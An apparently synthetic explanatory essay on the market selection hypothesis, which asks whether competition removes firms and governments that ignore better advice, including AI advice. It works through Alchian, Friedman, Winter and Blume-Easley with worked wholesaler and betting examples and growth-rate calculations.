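# When Competition Eliminates Firms and Governments That Ignore Better Advice

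## The claim that competition removes those who ignore better advice

Market selection is the process by which competition makes firms with good results grow and firms with bad results shrink or close, so that the successful ones eventually make up most of an industry. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), Alchian argued that a firm's results decide whether it survives, whatever reasoning lay behind them. Economists developed this idea into the market selection hypothesis, which holds that actors who behave as if they were rational and well informed come to dominate markets. Blume and Easley reviewed the later theory in *Market Competition and Selection* (2007) and concluded that the hypothesis is true in some economies and false in others.

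Suppose a firm can get advice that is better than its own judgement, perhaps from a consultant, a statistical forecast or an AI system, but refuses to follow it. According to the argument, rivals who do follow it will get better results, and eventually only they will remain. People now make the same argument about governments.

### Two wholesalers

Two hypothetical garden furniture wholesalers, Arden and Brook, each sell £100 million worth a year. Both pay for the same demand forecast, which recommends how much to order for the coming season. Arden orders the recommended amount. Brook's purchasing director, who has thirty years in the trade, reads the forecast and usually overrules it. The forecast's recommendations are better than her decisions, and following them is worth about £1 million a year because it reduces unsold stock and missed sales. Arden therefore makes a profit of £4 million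 a year and Brook makes £3 million.

On these figures, competition does not force Brook out of the market. It makes money and can continue to do so as long as its owners are content with £3 million.

Brook will disappear only if Arden uses its advantage against it. Suppose Arden cuts its prices by 3.5 percent and, for simplicity, both firms keep selling the same quantities. Arden's profit falls to £500,000 a year. Brook has to match the cut to keep its customers, and now loses £500,000 a year. If Brook has £5 million in reserve, it can bear that for ten years. Arden may well prefer its current £4 million a year to a decade of such low profits. A gentler option is for Arden to spend its extra £1 million a year on new warehouses and gradually win customers from Brook until Brook can no longer cover its fixed costs.

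Losses alone do not close a firm either. Blume and Easley describe two ways economists have supposed losses lead to closure. A firm that funds itself from retained earnings uses them up. Investors in a firm that relies on outside money will not put in more, and may want their money back. Both processes take time, and a patient bank or a rich owner can keep a losing firm open much longer.

Even if Brook closes, that will not be enough to show that competition removes those who ignore better advice. Someone else will serve its old customers, and if it is a newcomer whose founder also trusts his own judgment over any forecast, the industry will still have a firm that ignores forecasts.

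### The terms

Two different processes can change how an industry decides. Selection is a change in the mix of actors because some grow, shrink or disappear, without any of them changing its behaviour. Adaptation is a change in an actor's own behaviour, by learning, copying or trial and error. If Brook closes, that is selection. If its purchasing director retires and her successor follows the forecast, that is adaptation. (Alchian put the contrast as one between firms that adapt to their environment and an environment that adopts the firms which happen to suit it.)

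Better advice means advice that, when followed, gives better results on average than the actor's own judgement does, by a stated measure. Because the standard is an average, Brook's director can be right this spring and next even if the forecast is better advice. The same forecast can be worse advice for a competitor with an exceptional buyer, because the comparison is with each actor's own judgement. The test is results rather than accuracy. A firm can have an excellent reason to believe a forecast and still lose money by acting on it, if its suppliers cannot deliver what the forecast calls for. Philosophers have mostly asked about accuracy. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), for instance, examines when it is rational to defer to AI systems that are more accurate than human experts.

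A deferring actor is a firm or government that usually follows the better advice, and a non-deferring actor is one that usually does not. Few organisations follow or ignore an adviser completely, so *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) models partial deference. An organisation chooses a number α between 0 and 1, then carries out α times the AI's recommendation plus (1 − α) times a reference recommendation from an independently validated process. If the AI recommends ordering 1,000 tables, the reference process recommends 800 and α is 0.75, the firm orders 950. In this model, a deferring actor's α is usually close to 1.

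The argument is weaker for firms that partly follow better advice. For many stocking decisions near the best order size, the cost of a mistake grows roughly with its square, so a buyer who moves halfway from her own figure to a correct forecast avoids about three quarters of the cost. If Brook's director always moved halfway, Arden's advantage over her would be £250,000 a year instead of £1 million.

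The survival criterion is the result that decides whether an actor continues. For a firm it is solvency, which means that in the long run the firm must take in more than it spends or find someone willing to cover the gap. For a democratic government it is re-election, and for a state it is independence. The criterion need not match what anyone in the organisation is trying to achieve, or what an outsider would call good performance.

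### Death, shrinkage and conversion

People who say that competition "removes" those who ignore good advice may have any of three outcomes in mind.

A firm, government or state that ignores better advice may die, shrink or convert. A firm dies when it closes or a rival absorbs it, a government when it loses office, and a state when it loses its independence. An actor that shrinks goes on ignoring the advice, but with fewer customers, fewer seats in parliament or less influence among its neighbours. One that converts gives in and follows the advice. A takeover can count as death or conversion. If Arden buys Brook and folds it into its own warehouses, Brook has died, but if an investment fund buys Brook, keeps it running and orders the purchasing department to follow the forecast, Brook has converted.

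These outcomes are easy to confuse because they can produce the same market share for deferring firms. Suppose five of ten equal-sized wholesalers follow the forecast, so deferring firms make half of all sales. Some years later, deferring firms make 80 percent of sales. Any of the following histories would give that result.

| What happened | Firms left | Non-deferring firms left | Sales by deferring firms |
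|---|---|---|---|
| Death: three non-deferring firms closed and deferring firms took their customers | 7 | 2 | 80% |
| Shrinkage: each non-deferring firm fell from 10% of sales to 4% | 10 | 5 | 80% |
| Conversion: three non-deferring firms began to follow the forecast | 10 | 2 | 80% |

Death and shrinkage are selection, while conversion is adaptation. The difference matters a great deal to an owner, who would much prefer conversion to bankruptcy. Someone who wants human judgement to keep mattering in business loses about as much from either, and might find shrinkage the least bad, since it leaves all five sceptical firms operating.

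A few failures can also frighten many firms into converting, so a low failure rate does not show that competition is weak. Nor does a wave of conversions prove that the firms would have failed if they had refused, since firms copy one another for many reasons.

### Five conditions

The full claim, that competition removes non-deferring actors and leaves deferring ones in their place, holds only where all of these conditions do.

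1. The advice is better by the measure that decides survival. Arden's forecast passes, since unsold tables cost money and money keeps a wholesaler alive. A forecast that gave customers faster deliveries, at a price they would not pay, would be better by one measure and ruinous by the one that counts.
2. Some rivals follow the advice. If every wholesaler overrules the forecast, Brook is no worse off than the rest and the industry can carry on like that indefinitely.
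3. The gain shows in results, above the noise and in time. Noise is variation in results that has nothing to do with the quality of decisions. One wet summer can easily cost a seller of garden furniture more than the £1 million a year that separates Arden from Brook. Delay does similar damage: a wholesaler sees the result of an order within months, while a government that plans a railway may wait twenty years.
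4. Worse results shrink or remove an actor. They need not, if the actor has slack, meaning reserves, profits or protection that let it survive worse results than its rivals. Brook's £3 million profit is slack. So is a local monopoly, or a government guarantee.
5. Whoever takes the actor's place follows the advice. "Place" here means the customers, the office or the territory, and the successor may be an existing rival or a newcomer.

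Each of the five conditions sounds reasonable alone, which makes the whole claim seem safer than it is. Even if each is likely, all five together may be unlikely. If each had an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others, all five would hold only about a third of the time. This figure illustrates the problem and is not an estimate, because the conditions are surely not independent in practice. For example, a market with tight margins tends to satisfy the fourth condition and to help with the third.

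The outcome also depends on which condition fails. If the fifth fails, actors are replaced but the refusal to follow advice persists. If the second, third or fourth fails, competition has little effect, or works slowly and mostly by luck. If the first fails, competition can close the firms that follow the advice and leave the market to those that ignore it.

Conversion can happen without all of these conditions. Brook's owners might read Arden's accounts, see the missing million and overrule their purchasing director the same afternoon. This requires a rival that follows the forecast and a visible gain, but Brook need not fail, be replaced or even be in danger.

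### Why AI makes the question pressing

AI systems now advise firms and officials on a large scale, and some writers hold that competition will leave no choice but to follow them. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe how people could gradually lose influence over economies and states. They expect decision-makers everywhere to face pressure to reduce human involvement, and write that those who resist "will eventually be displaced by those who do not". They are predicting death, or at least severe shrinkage. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), on law and AI, predicts conversion, in which companies that would prefer to keep their human employees may have to replace them to compete with more automated firms. If either prediction is right, a board's or a cabinet's wish to keep its own judgement in charge will make little difference, and it matters which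 of the five conditions hold for it.

*Firm Data on AI* (2026), by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, reports a survey of executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026. It found that 69 percent of the firms used AI. The executives spent an average of 1.5 hours a week using it, and 89 percent reported no effect on sales per employee over the previous three years. The third condition requires the gain to show in firms' results, and that was not yet happening in most firms at the start of 2026, though the same executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4 percent over the next three years. Using AI is also very different from deferring to it, and the most common use was generating text, followed by creating images and other visual content.

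Trust in AI's judgement still seems to be spreading, starting with executives. *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* (Peck, 2026) reported on an August 2026 survey by the research company Charter of 5,002 American office workers who use AI at work. Of the executives, 32.8 percent said they trusted AI more than their own judgement, compared with 16.3 percent of staff who manage nobody. As Peck points out, the survey measured whether people say they trust AI, not whether executives follow its advice when a decision matters. For the second condition, it is therefore only a hint that some rivals may be willing to follow such advice.

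Officials use these systems too. Britain's interior ministry, the Home Office, uses two generative AI tools in every asylum decision, one to summarise the claimant's case and one to search policy, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an October 2026 investigation by the digital-rights campaigners Open Rights Group. Specialist staff checked 0.3 percent of the summaries produced between April and July. The tools inform decisions and do not recommend them, but an official who works from a summary that nobody has checked has already handed over part of the judging.

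### Firms, states and governments in office

The Home Office has no competitor, because no other ministry decides the same asylum claims with a different tool and takes over the work if it does it better. Governments differ from firms in this respect, whatever the quality of the advice.

A large economy has millions of firms. They often fail, new ones open all the time, and customers can switch from one to another in a day. Competition between firms therefore consists of many small trials. Luck ruins some well-run firms and rescues some badly run ones, but a real advantage may show up over thousands of trials.

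States are few and rarely disappear. The United Nations has 193 members and can go a decade without losing one. When a state does disappear, the cause may have little to do with the advice its ministers took. Czechoslovakia ceased to exist in 1993 because the leaders of its two republics agreed to split the country. A state can govern itself badly for generations and grow poorer than its neighbours yet remain independent, which makes the fourth condition doubtful. The third condition is weaker too, because there are too few cases for good and bad luck to cancel out.

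Voters can replace a government every few years without harming the state, so governments are removed often. But a government stays in office by winning votes, which depend on what people notice, whom they blame and what they think of the alternative. A defeated party goes into opposition, often with the same leaders and the same opinion of the experts, and may return to office after the next election. Voters also have very few parties to choose from, and they can elect a government that follows the better advice only if one of those parties intends to follow it.

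## Alchian's selection argument, Friedman's stronger version and their critics

Alchian wrote his 1950 article during a dispute over whether firms behave as economics textbooks describe. The textbook firm expands until the cost of making one more unit equals the revenue from that unit, which maximizes its profit. In 1946 the economist Richard Lester argued that the theory must be wrong because businessmen do not calculate like this, and Fritz Machlup replied that they do and that the theory must therefore be right. Levallois (2008) traced the article's history in *One Analogy Can Hide Another* and found that Alchian later called both positions irrelevant. Alchian argued that if results decide survival, an economist can often predict which kinds of firm will survive without knowing how any manager thinks.

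Alchian also had practical reasons to doubt that managers could find the most profitable course in advance. At RAND, a research organisation funded by the US Air Force, he studied the cost of building 22 types of wartime aircraft. The usual formula for predicting labour costs was wrong by an average of 25 percent for a run of 1,000 planes. If two designs differ in cost by less than that, nobody can reliably say beforehand which is cheaper.

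### Why "maximise profit" gives no guidance

Suppose a wholesaler has two plans for the summer. Ordering heavily would earn £4 million on average, with results ranging from a loss of £2 million to a profit of £10 million. Ordering cautiously would earn £3 million on average, with results between £2 million and £4 million. Alchian called it nonsensical to ask which of two such plans maximises profit, because each has a range of possible outcomes, the ranges overlap, and only one outcome will happen. Someone may be able to work out after the summer which plan would have earned more, but nobody can follow an instruction to choose that plan beforehand.

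Alchian objected that choosing the plan with the higher average outcome ignores the spread of outcomes, which is the uncertainty that made the choice hard. Likewise, an adviser whose recommendations do better on average may still recommend plans that a cautious owner would sensibly refuse. Dutta and Radner later showed that the rules with the highest expected profit are not those with the best long-run chance of survival.

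### The travellers from Chicago

Alchian replaced the aim of maximum profit with selection by the market, in which firms that realise a profit survive and firms that make losses disappear. A firm only has to do better than its actual competitors, not a perfect one, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if everyone is loafing.

A firm can make a profit without beating its rivals, though Alchian treated the two as the same test. Brook, the wholesaler that overrules its forecast, earns less than Arden but still makes a profit. The two tests give the same result only when prices are so low that the second-best firm loses money.

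To show how the market could sort firms that had no foresight, Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict that everyone still moving will soon be on it. Those travellers were lucky, though onlookers might call them wise. If the petrol stations moved to another road, some of the stranded travellers could set off again, and the pattern of traffic would change although nobody had changed route. In Alchian's terms, the environment adopts travellers who happen to be on the right road, whereas a traveller who bought a map and switched roads would be adapting.

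The prediction is about the whole group and need not hold for any one member. Alchian's business example was a rise in wages. Even if every employer truthfully tells a survey that he will not change the size of his workforce, firms that happen to use less labour relative to capital now have lower costs than the rest. More of them survive, so the average firm in the industry ends up using less labour. By the same reasoning, deference to AI advisers could spread even if every sceptical firm told a survey it would never follow one, because the firms that already defer could grow while the others shrink.

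However, Alchian's argument depends on the travellers being varied and willing to take risks. If none of them had taken the right road, they would all have run out of petrol.

Alchian also expected that as the world became more uncertain, profits would be more likely to go to venturesome and lucky people than to careful people who gather facts. He concluded from the mathematician Émile Borel's coin-tossing model that a firm could last a century by chance. Firms that take good advice are among the careful fact-gatherers, so by his argument, good advice should help a firm least in the most uncertain trades.

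Alchian deliberately began with an extreme case, the random travellers, and then added firms that imitate successful rivals and learn by trial and error. He doubted that trial and error would lead them to the best course. A nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks can crawl to the top of one rock, but it may never reach the top of the mound, because it would have to climb down first. Following an adviser can likewise require a firm to do worse before it does better. A wholesaler that orders by the forecast but keeps its old delivery contracts may do worse in its first year and go back to its buyer's judgement, even if changing the contracts as well would have paid. When conditions keep changing, a firm also cannot compare this year's result with what another choice would have brought, so it learns only whether the result was tolerable.

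### From better than rivals to the best possible

Stephen Enke, the colleague who had urged Alchian to publish, drew a stronger conclusion in 1951. In a passage that Blume and Easley quote, he wrote that where firms compete actively, natural selection will tend in the long run to leave only firms that have come close to the best possible position, by luck or by skill. Economists could then predict the outcome as if every firm knew how to maximise its long-run profit. Enke made an exception for industries of isolated monopolies.

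Whether only firms using the best method survive depends on how far competition pushes prices down. Arden's price cut left it with a small profit and pushed Brook into loss. A third wholesaler with an even better way of ordering could cut prices further, until Arden lost money too. If this continued, only firms using the best available method would cover their costs. But a firm must already be using that method and must choose to undercut the others instead of keeping its price and enjoying the profit. Conditions must also stay stable long enough for the process to finish.

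Friedman, who had refereed Alchian's article for the *Journal of Political Economy*, gave the argument its best-known form in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953). He wanted to show that economists should judge a theory by its predictions and not by the realism of its assumptions. In his example, an expert billiard player makes shots as if he knew the formulas for the balls' paths and could solve them instantly. Nobody believes he does this, but he would not be an expert if he could not somehow reach much the same result. Friedman argued that, under a wide range of circumstances, firms similarly behave as if they were maximising their expected returns with full knowledge of costs and demand. He wrote of expected returns because he accepted Alchian's point that nobody can deliberately maximise realised profit.

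Selection is one of Friedman's reasons for confidence in this. A firm might act from habit or even by chance. When its behaviour happens to match what a rational and informed maximiser would do, it prospers and gains resources to expand. Otherwise, it tends to lose resources and can continue only if outsiders supply more.

Alchian and Friedman both used leaves to illustrate their arguments. Alchian compared leaves with one another, explaining that they grow on the sunny side of a building because those that happen to get more light grow faster. Friedman compared them with an ideal, saying that leaves lie as if each had sought the most light it could get, given its neighbours.

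Friedman's account does not allow for a firm like Brook, which does not maximise but is not losing resources either. To rule out such a firm, he needs Enke's premise that competition has already eliminated any profit that could keep a second-best firm in business. He also needs firms' behaviour to persist. If a firm's decisions were random, one good year would not help predict the next, and its profits would not finance the growth of any particular way of doing business. Friedman does not argue for either premise in his passage on natural selection.

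Friedman relied less on the selection argument than on the long record of economists applying the hypothesis without the facts contradicting it. His case could therefore hold even if the selection argument failed. People who predict that competition will remove firms that refuse AI advice have no comparable record.

Scholars disagree about how far Friedman departed from Alchian. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* (2017), the introduction to a journal's special issue, calls Alchian's version much milder because he claimed only relative superiority. Levallois reads Alchian as expecting industries to consist eventually of maximising firms, much as a physicist can predict the behaviour of a gas without knowing the path of any molecule. Alchian's remark that survival may push firms "toward the unknowable optimum" gives this reading some support. But he also warned that an economist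 may be "pushing his luck too far" in arguing that firms' actions will converge on what perfect foresight would have chosen, which is hard to reconcile with Friedman's conclusion.

Some later readers have gone further than Friedman. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, Manne and Zywicki (2014) use Alchian to argue that the apparent defects of profitable firms, such as conservatism and excessive bureaucracy, may restrain the biases of the people who work in them. They take the persistence of these traits as strong evidence for this view. By the same logic, a wholesaler that has overruled its forecasters for thirty years and still makes money probably has a good reason. So people can use the belief that survivors must be doing something right to defend firms that ignore advice as easily as to criticize them. Alchian's test supports neither use, because it shows only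 that a firm made money against the rivals it happened to face.

### What has to persist

Edith Penrose, an economist who studied firms, criticized the biological comparison in 1952. She objected that Alchian had abandoned the study of what firms are trying to do, and that his account had no clear counterpart to heredity. Levallois (2011), in *Why Were Biological Analogies in Economics "A Bad Thing"?*, found that she also suspected such analogies of conservative bias, as in social Darwinism. Alchian replied in 1953 that his theory did not depend on biology. An earlier draft had not mentioned biology, and readers had urged him to add the comparison to make the theory easier to understand.

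This reply answers the complaint about analogy but leaves the question of heredity open. Selection in markets, as in nature, needs traits that last. The travellers from Chicago keep to the roads they first picked. If they chose again at random at every junction, those still moving at noon would have been lucky, and would be no more likely than anyone else to choose well in the afternoon. Alchian named imitation as the counterpart to heredity, but imitation is a kind of adaptation, because it passes a method from one firm to another. It does not explain why a firm's own behaviour should stay the same from one year to the next.

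Winter (1964), in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, set out to establish when Friedman's claim would hold. He built simple models of an industry and found that the answer depended on several assumptions that Friedman had not mentioned, as Winter (2016), in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, later recalled. One assumption was persistence, which requires profits to finance more of the behaviour that earned them. A successful firm must therefore expand and run its new branches as it ran the old ones. If Arden opens a second warehouse whose manager overrules the forecast, the expansion does not spread Arden's method.

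Weak competition can also stop firms from looking for better rules. Winter (1971), in *Satisficing, Selection, and the Innovating Remnant*, analysed a competitive industry whose firms satisfice, meaning that they keep a rule as long as its results are good enough. If every firm is comfortable, the industry can settle into a state where nobody tries anything better. To prevent this, some remnant of firms has to keep experimenting without being forced to.

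Researchers at the Carnegie Institute of Technology offered a realistic explanation of why firms' behavior persists. They studied firms directly in the 1950s and early 1960s and found that managers mostly made everyday decisions about prices, output and inputs by following standard operating procedures rather than working out the best choice each time. Winter noticed that these researchers described firms convincingly but said little about competition between them, while his own work dealt with competition but lacked a convincing account of the firm.

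He and Richard Nelson, a colleague from RAND, combined the two. In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (Nelson and Winter 1982), firms have certain capabilities and decision rules at any given time and search for better ones, and the most profitable firms tend to drive out the others. Routines, the theory's counterpart to heredity, are settled ways of deciding that persist in an organisation and that others may copy. A routine need not be the best way of deciding, or even one that anyone chose deliberately. According to Winter, routines rest partly on the habits and skills of the people who carry them out, and much of what people do often in the same circumstances becomes automatic.

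### Building the process into the theory

The economist Tjalling Koopmans accepted for the sake of argument that competition punishes firms that fail to maximise profit. He wrote in 1957 that if this is why economists believe in maximisation, they should build their theories on the punishment itself, since it leads to maximisation only in some circumstances.

Blume and Easley (2002) examined the selection argument in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*. In their first model, each firm can invest only what its owner leaves in the business. A firm that maximises profit drives out one that does not, provided that the profit maximiser consistently earns a higher return and the two owners are equally patient.

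The result can reverse if one owner is more patient. Patience is measured by the discount factor, which is how much £1 next year is worth to the owner today. A firm shrinks to nothing if its yearly return multiplied by its owner's discount factor stays below a rival's by a steady margin. Suppose a well-advised firm turns each £100 into £110 a year, and its owner values £1 next year at 90p today. The product is 1.10 × 0.90 = 0.99. A badly advised rival turns £100 into only £106, but its owner values next year's £1 at 96p, so the product is about 1.02. If these figures hold, the badly advised firm takes over because its owner leaves more money in it.

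Even when only profit-maximising firms survive, the economy may not behave as textbooks predict. As capital moves between firms, output and prices change, and this changes which firms are more profitable. The economy can therefore cycle without ever reaching the efficient state. When Blume and Easley let firms raise money from investors, they found even less support for the selection hypothesis, because investors with mistaken expectations could grow richer and keep funding firms that did not maximise profit.

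Nelson and Winter had already seen that the profit ranking of decision rules might change with market conditions. Suppose the forecast is worth £1 million a year to a wholesaler while few others follow it. Its followers all order the same tables in the same month, so once eight wholesalers in ten follow it, the factories charge each of them an extra £1.2 million a year for the rush. A firm that ignores the forecast and orders later now earns £200,000 a year more than each follower. Even if the forecast is as accurate as ever, it is no longer better advice, and competition will favour ignoring it until enough firms stop following it. At some share of followers between these two cases, both methods earn the same and both survive.

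Hodgson (1994), in *Optimisation and Evolution*, re-examined Winter's critique and asked what maximising behaviour means in an evolving economy. He found no obvious or straightforward answer. One firm may earn the most this year, another may earn the most over thirty years, and a third may be the most likely to survive that long. A claim that one adviser is better than another therefore has to specify the period as well as the measure, such as profit or survival.

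### Following advice as a routine

Alchian separated the probability that someone tries a behaviour, such as following an adviser, from the probability that the behaviour survives once tried, and he saw no reason to assume that if one is high, the other is too. Suppose 1,000 wholesalers open in the same year and 20 of them routinely follow a forecast. After ten years, 60 percent of the followers are still in business, compared with 40 percent of the rest. Despite this large advantage, the survivors are 12 followers and 392 others, so the followers' share has risen only from 2 percent to 3 percent. If half the wholesalers had followed the forecast from the start, followers would make up 60 percent of the survivors.

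*Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* describes models of competition by Carroll and Harrison in which weaker strategies often survive against stronger ones if they gain a large enough foothold early. Firms that rely on their managers' judgement have had the whole history of business to gain such a foothold, so firms that start following better advice now may not displace them.

Alchian's argument therefore supports only a modest claim about advice. If some firms keep following an adviser and get better results than the rivals they actually face, they are more likely to survive, and their share of the industry will tend to rise. *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that those who resist will eventually be displaced, which is a much stronger claim and needs at least the premises that Enke and Friedman added.

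Firms may find it harder to keep following better advice than to start. Suppose every wholesaler follows the forecast in about half its seasons, depending on who runs purchasing and how the previous year went. In any one season, the firms that follow it earn £1 million more on average than those that do not, but over twenty years every firm earns about the same. Competition therefore has no lasting difference between firms to act on, even though following the forecast was the better choice on average in every season.

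A firm with a written policy may not follow it consistently. Winter distinguishes a nominal routine, the procedure on paper, from the true routine, what people repeatedly do. A board can order its buyers to follow a forecast while the buyers keep adjusting the figures as they always have. The firm's profits then depend on the adjusted orders, so competition selects on those orders rather than on the policy.

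An adviser can also change while a firm's routine of following it stays the same. If a supplier replaces its forecasting method, the past success of firms that followed the old forecasts is weak evidence about the new ones. Firms that follow AI advisers often face this problem because developers frequently replace their models. Alchian thought that success often depends on being willing to abandon a rule when conditions have changed, and a firm that always defers to its adviser has given up that option.

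## How fast a better-advised rival gains ground

If some firms keep earning more by following better advice, how quickly they take over an industry depends mainly on the growth gap, g. This is the difference in yearly growth rate between firms that defer to the advice and firms that don't.

If the two groups start with equal capacity and the deferring firms grow faster by g a year, after T years they have e^(gT) times the capacity of the others, where e is about 2.718. The non-deferring share falls from 50 percent to 10 percent when this ratio reaches 9. That takes ln 9 / g years, or about 2.2 / g, where ln is the natural logarithm. It takes about 220 years with a growth gap of 1 percent a year, 44 years with 5 percent, and 11 years with 20 percent.

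The same method works for any other change in shares, because e^(gT) multiplies whatever ratio the groups start from.

| Fall in the non-deferring share | g = 1% | g = 2% | g = 5% | g = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 98% to 50% | 389 years | 195 years | 78 years | 19 years |
| From 50% to 10% | 220 years | 110 years | 44 years | 11 years |
| From 10% to 1% | 240 years | 120 years | 48 years | 12 years |

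A new way of deciding spends most of its time being rare. With a growth gap of 5 percent, deferring firms gain about 1.25 percentage points of the market a year when they hold half of it, but only a tenth of a point a year when they hold 2 percent. (These are continuously compounded rates. Ordinary yearly percentages give slightly longer times.)

### From better results to faster growth

A firm that earns more grows faster only if it invests some of the extra money in capacity. Suppose Arden, the wholesaler that follows its forecast, and Brook, which overrules it, each have £25 million invested in warehouses, vans and stock. Arden's profit of £4 million is a return of 16 percent, and Brook's £3 million is a return of 12 percent. Following the forecast adds profit equal to only 1 percent of sales, but that raises the return by 4 percentage points because each pound of capital supports £4 of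 sales.

If both firms reinvest half their profits and their returns stay the same as they expand, Arden grows by 8 percent a year and Brook by 6 percent. At those rates, Brook's share of their combined sales would take about 110 years to fall from 50 percent to 10 percent, and after 20 years it would still be about 40 percent. If the market had grown enough to absorb both firms' output, Brook's own sales would have more than tripled by then, and its owners might see nothing wrong. They could also stop the decline in share by reinvesting £2 million a year instead of £1.5 million.

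Borrowing widens the growth gap. If both firms borrowed half their capital at the same interest rate, and kept that proportion as they grew, the forecast's £1 million a year would be a return on £12.5 million of the owners' money instead of £25 million. The gap would double to 4 percent, and Brook would fall to 10 percent in 55 years.

### Betting against a better-informed trader

Economists can calculate the growth gap exactly in asset markets, where traders' wealth determines how much they can trade. In a simple version of their model, each round ends in outcome A or B, and A has a true probability of 60 percent. A ticket for either outcome pays £1 if that outcome happens. Traders stake all their wealth every round, dividing it between the two tickets in proportion to how likely they think each outcome is.

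One trader follows an adviser who knows the true odds, and stakes 60 percent of his money on A and 40 percent on B. The second trusts his own judgement that the outcomes are equally likely, and stakes half on each. Both start with £100. Together they stake £110 on A and £90 on B, so a ticket that pays £1 if A happens costs 55p, and one that pays £1 if B happens costs 45p. If A happens, the first trader ends the round with about £109 and the second with £91. If B happens, the first has about £89 and the second £111.

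Whatever the prices, the ratio of the deferring trader's wealth to the non-deferring trader's is multiplied by 1.2 when A happens and by 0.8 when B does. In ten typical rounds, A happens six times and B four times, which multiplies the ratio by 1.2⁶ × 0.8⁴, or about 1.22, a growth gap of about 0.020 per round. At that rate, the non-deferring trader's share of wealth falls from 50 percent to 10 percent in about 109 rounds. That is under half a year if the rounds are trading days, and 27 years if they are quarters.

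The general formula uses relative entropy, which measures how far a set of beliefs is from the truth. For each outcome, divide the true probability by the probability the trader gives it, take the logarithm, and multiply by the true probability. Then add up the results:

I = Σ q ln(q/α)

Here q is the true probability of an outcome and α is the probability the trader assigns to it. Relative entropy is zero for a trader whose beliefs are exactly right and positive for everyone else. When two traders stake their wealth according to their beliefs, the gap between their growth rates is the difference between their relative entropies. The 50:50 trader's relative entropy is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.5), or 0.020, and the deferring trader's is zero, so the gap is 0.020.

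As with Brook's orders, the loss from an error grows roughly with the square of the error. If the non-deferring trader believed the odds were 55:45, he would take about 430 rounds to fall to 10 percent instead of 109. For the same reason, an adviser does not have to be perfect. If the advice put the odds at 58:42, the deferring trader would need 114 rounds to reduce the 50:50 trader to 10 percent.

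Exaggerating good advice can be worse than ignoring it. A trader who hears that A is more likely and moves to 75:25 has a relative entropy of 0.054, and would lose ground to the 50:50 trader. Muraviev (2012), in *Market Selection with Learning and Catching Up with the Joneses*, found a similar result in a much richer model, where traders estimate the economy's growth partly from a public signal. If traders differ only in their beliefs about average growth, the one with the most accurate forecast wins. But when some trust the signal too much and others too little, a trader who wrongly dismisses it as noise can survive while a badly overconfident one disappears.

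Staking wealth in proportion to the true odds is a form of the Kelly rule, which John Kelly published in 1956. The rule maximises the long-run growth rate of wealth, not the average gain. A gambler offered even money on an event with a 60 percent chance has the highest average winnings if he stakes everything every time, but his first loss ruins him. Under the Kelly rule, he stakes 20 percent of his wealth, which then typically grows by 2 percent a round. If he staked 40 percent, his wealth would slowly shrink.

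Practitioners usually stake less than the Kelly rule recommends because they do not know the true odds. The trading system in *Beyond Forecasting* (2026), a paper on AI agents in prediction markets, stakes a quarter of the Kelly amount for this reason. If the gambler's true chance of winning is 52 percent instead of 60 percent, staking 20 percent loses money in the long run, while staking 5 percent still makes a little.

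### What economists have proved

In 1992, Blume and Easley proved that if one trader's rule for saving and investing gives the highest expected growth in wealth share, that trader eventually holds all the wealth. Prices then settle where they would be if that trader were the only one. A trader has such a rule if he saves at least as large a fraction of his wealth as anyone else and divides it among assets according to the true odds. The theorem holds whether or not the traders are rational, so a rational trader whose wealth share grows more slowly can lose to an irrational one.

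Later theorems start from what traders want and believe. Alvaro Sandroni studied an economy whose assets are trees that bear an uncertain amount of fruit. He showed in 2000 that if all traders are equally patient and some have correct expectations, only those with correct expectations survive. Blume and Easley extended the result in 2006 to a wide class of economies with complete markets, in which traders can bet on every event that matters to them. The economy's total resources must also neither grow without limit nor dwindle to nothing. Under these conditions, a trader's attitude to risk does not affect survival.

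The proof relies on traders selling claims to wealth in futures they think are impossible. A trader who is certain that every round is 50:50 is also certain that A will happen half the time in the long run, so he will sell his claims to wealth in any future where A happens 60 percent of the time. The better-informed trader buys those claims and collects when A does happen 60 percent of the time. Without complete markets, the better-informed trader may be unable to buy them, and the result can fail.

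Patience can make up for mistaken beliefs, as it can for badly advised firms. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, combine the two in a survival index, the logarithm of a trader's discount factor minus the relative entropy of his beliefs. A trader vanishes if anyone else has a higher index. In the example above, the 50:50 trader would outlast the correctly advised one if he valued £1 next round at 97p today and his rival valued it at 95p.

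Even when all traders are equally patient, if nobody has correct beliefs, the trader whose beliefs are closest to the truth takes over and prices stay wrong. So if everybody ignores a good adviser, the market ends up in the hands of the trader whose beliefs were most accurate without the advice. Norman (2020), in *Market Selection with an Endogenous State*, describes this process round by round for traders with logarithmic utility, who value each doubling of their wealth equally. Under some further assumptions, a belief gains ground when it gave the actual outcome a higher probability than the average belief did, with the average weighted by each trader's share of consumption. Norman notes that this is the replicator dynamics, an equation from evolutionary game theory.

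AI traders can produce the same pattern quickly. In one market from the July 2026 experiments in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, large language models received signals of differing accuracy. The agent with the clean signal ended all five runs with at least 99.9 percent of the wealth. However, the other agents did not receive the clean signal, whereas a firm that overrules its forecast has usually seen it.

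### How long it takes in realistic markets

The theorems establish who survives in the end, but not how long that takes. To find out, LeBaron (2007) simulated a simple stock market in *Wealth Evolution and Distorted Financial Forecasts*. The simulated returns and risks resembled those of real markets, and traders adjusted their holdings every week. No trader changed strategy and trades did not affect prices, so money accumulated with the more successful strategies.

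In the first experiment, traders differed only in how much risk they accepted. The group whose strategy had the highest long-run growth took 30 to 40 simulated years to pull clearly ahead. Results still varied widely from run to run after 500 years.

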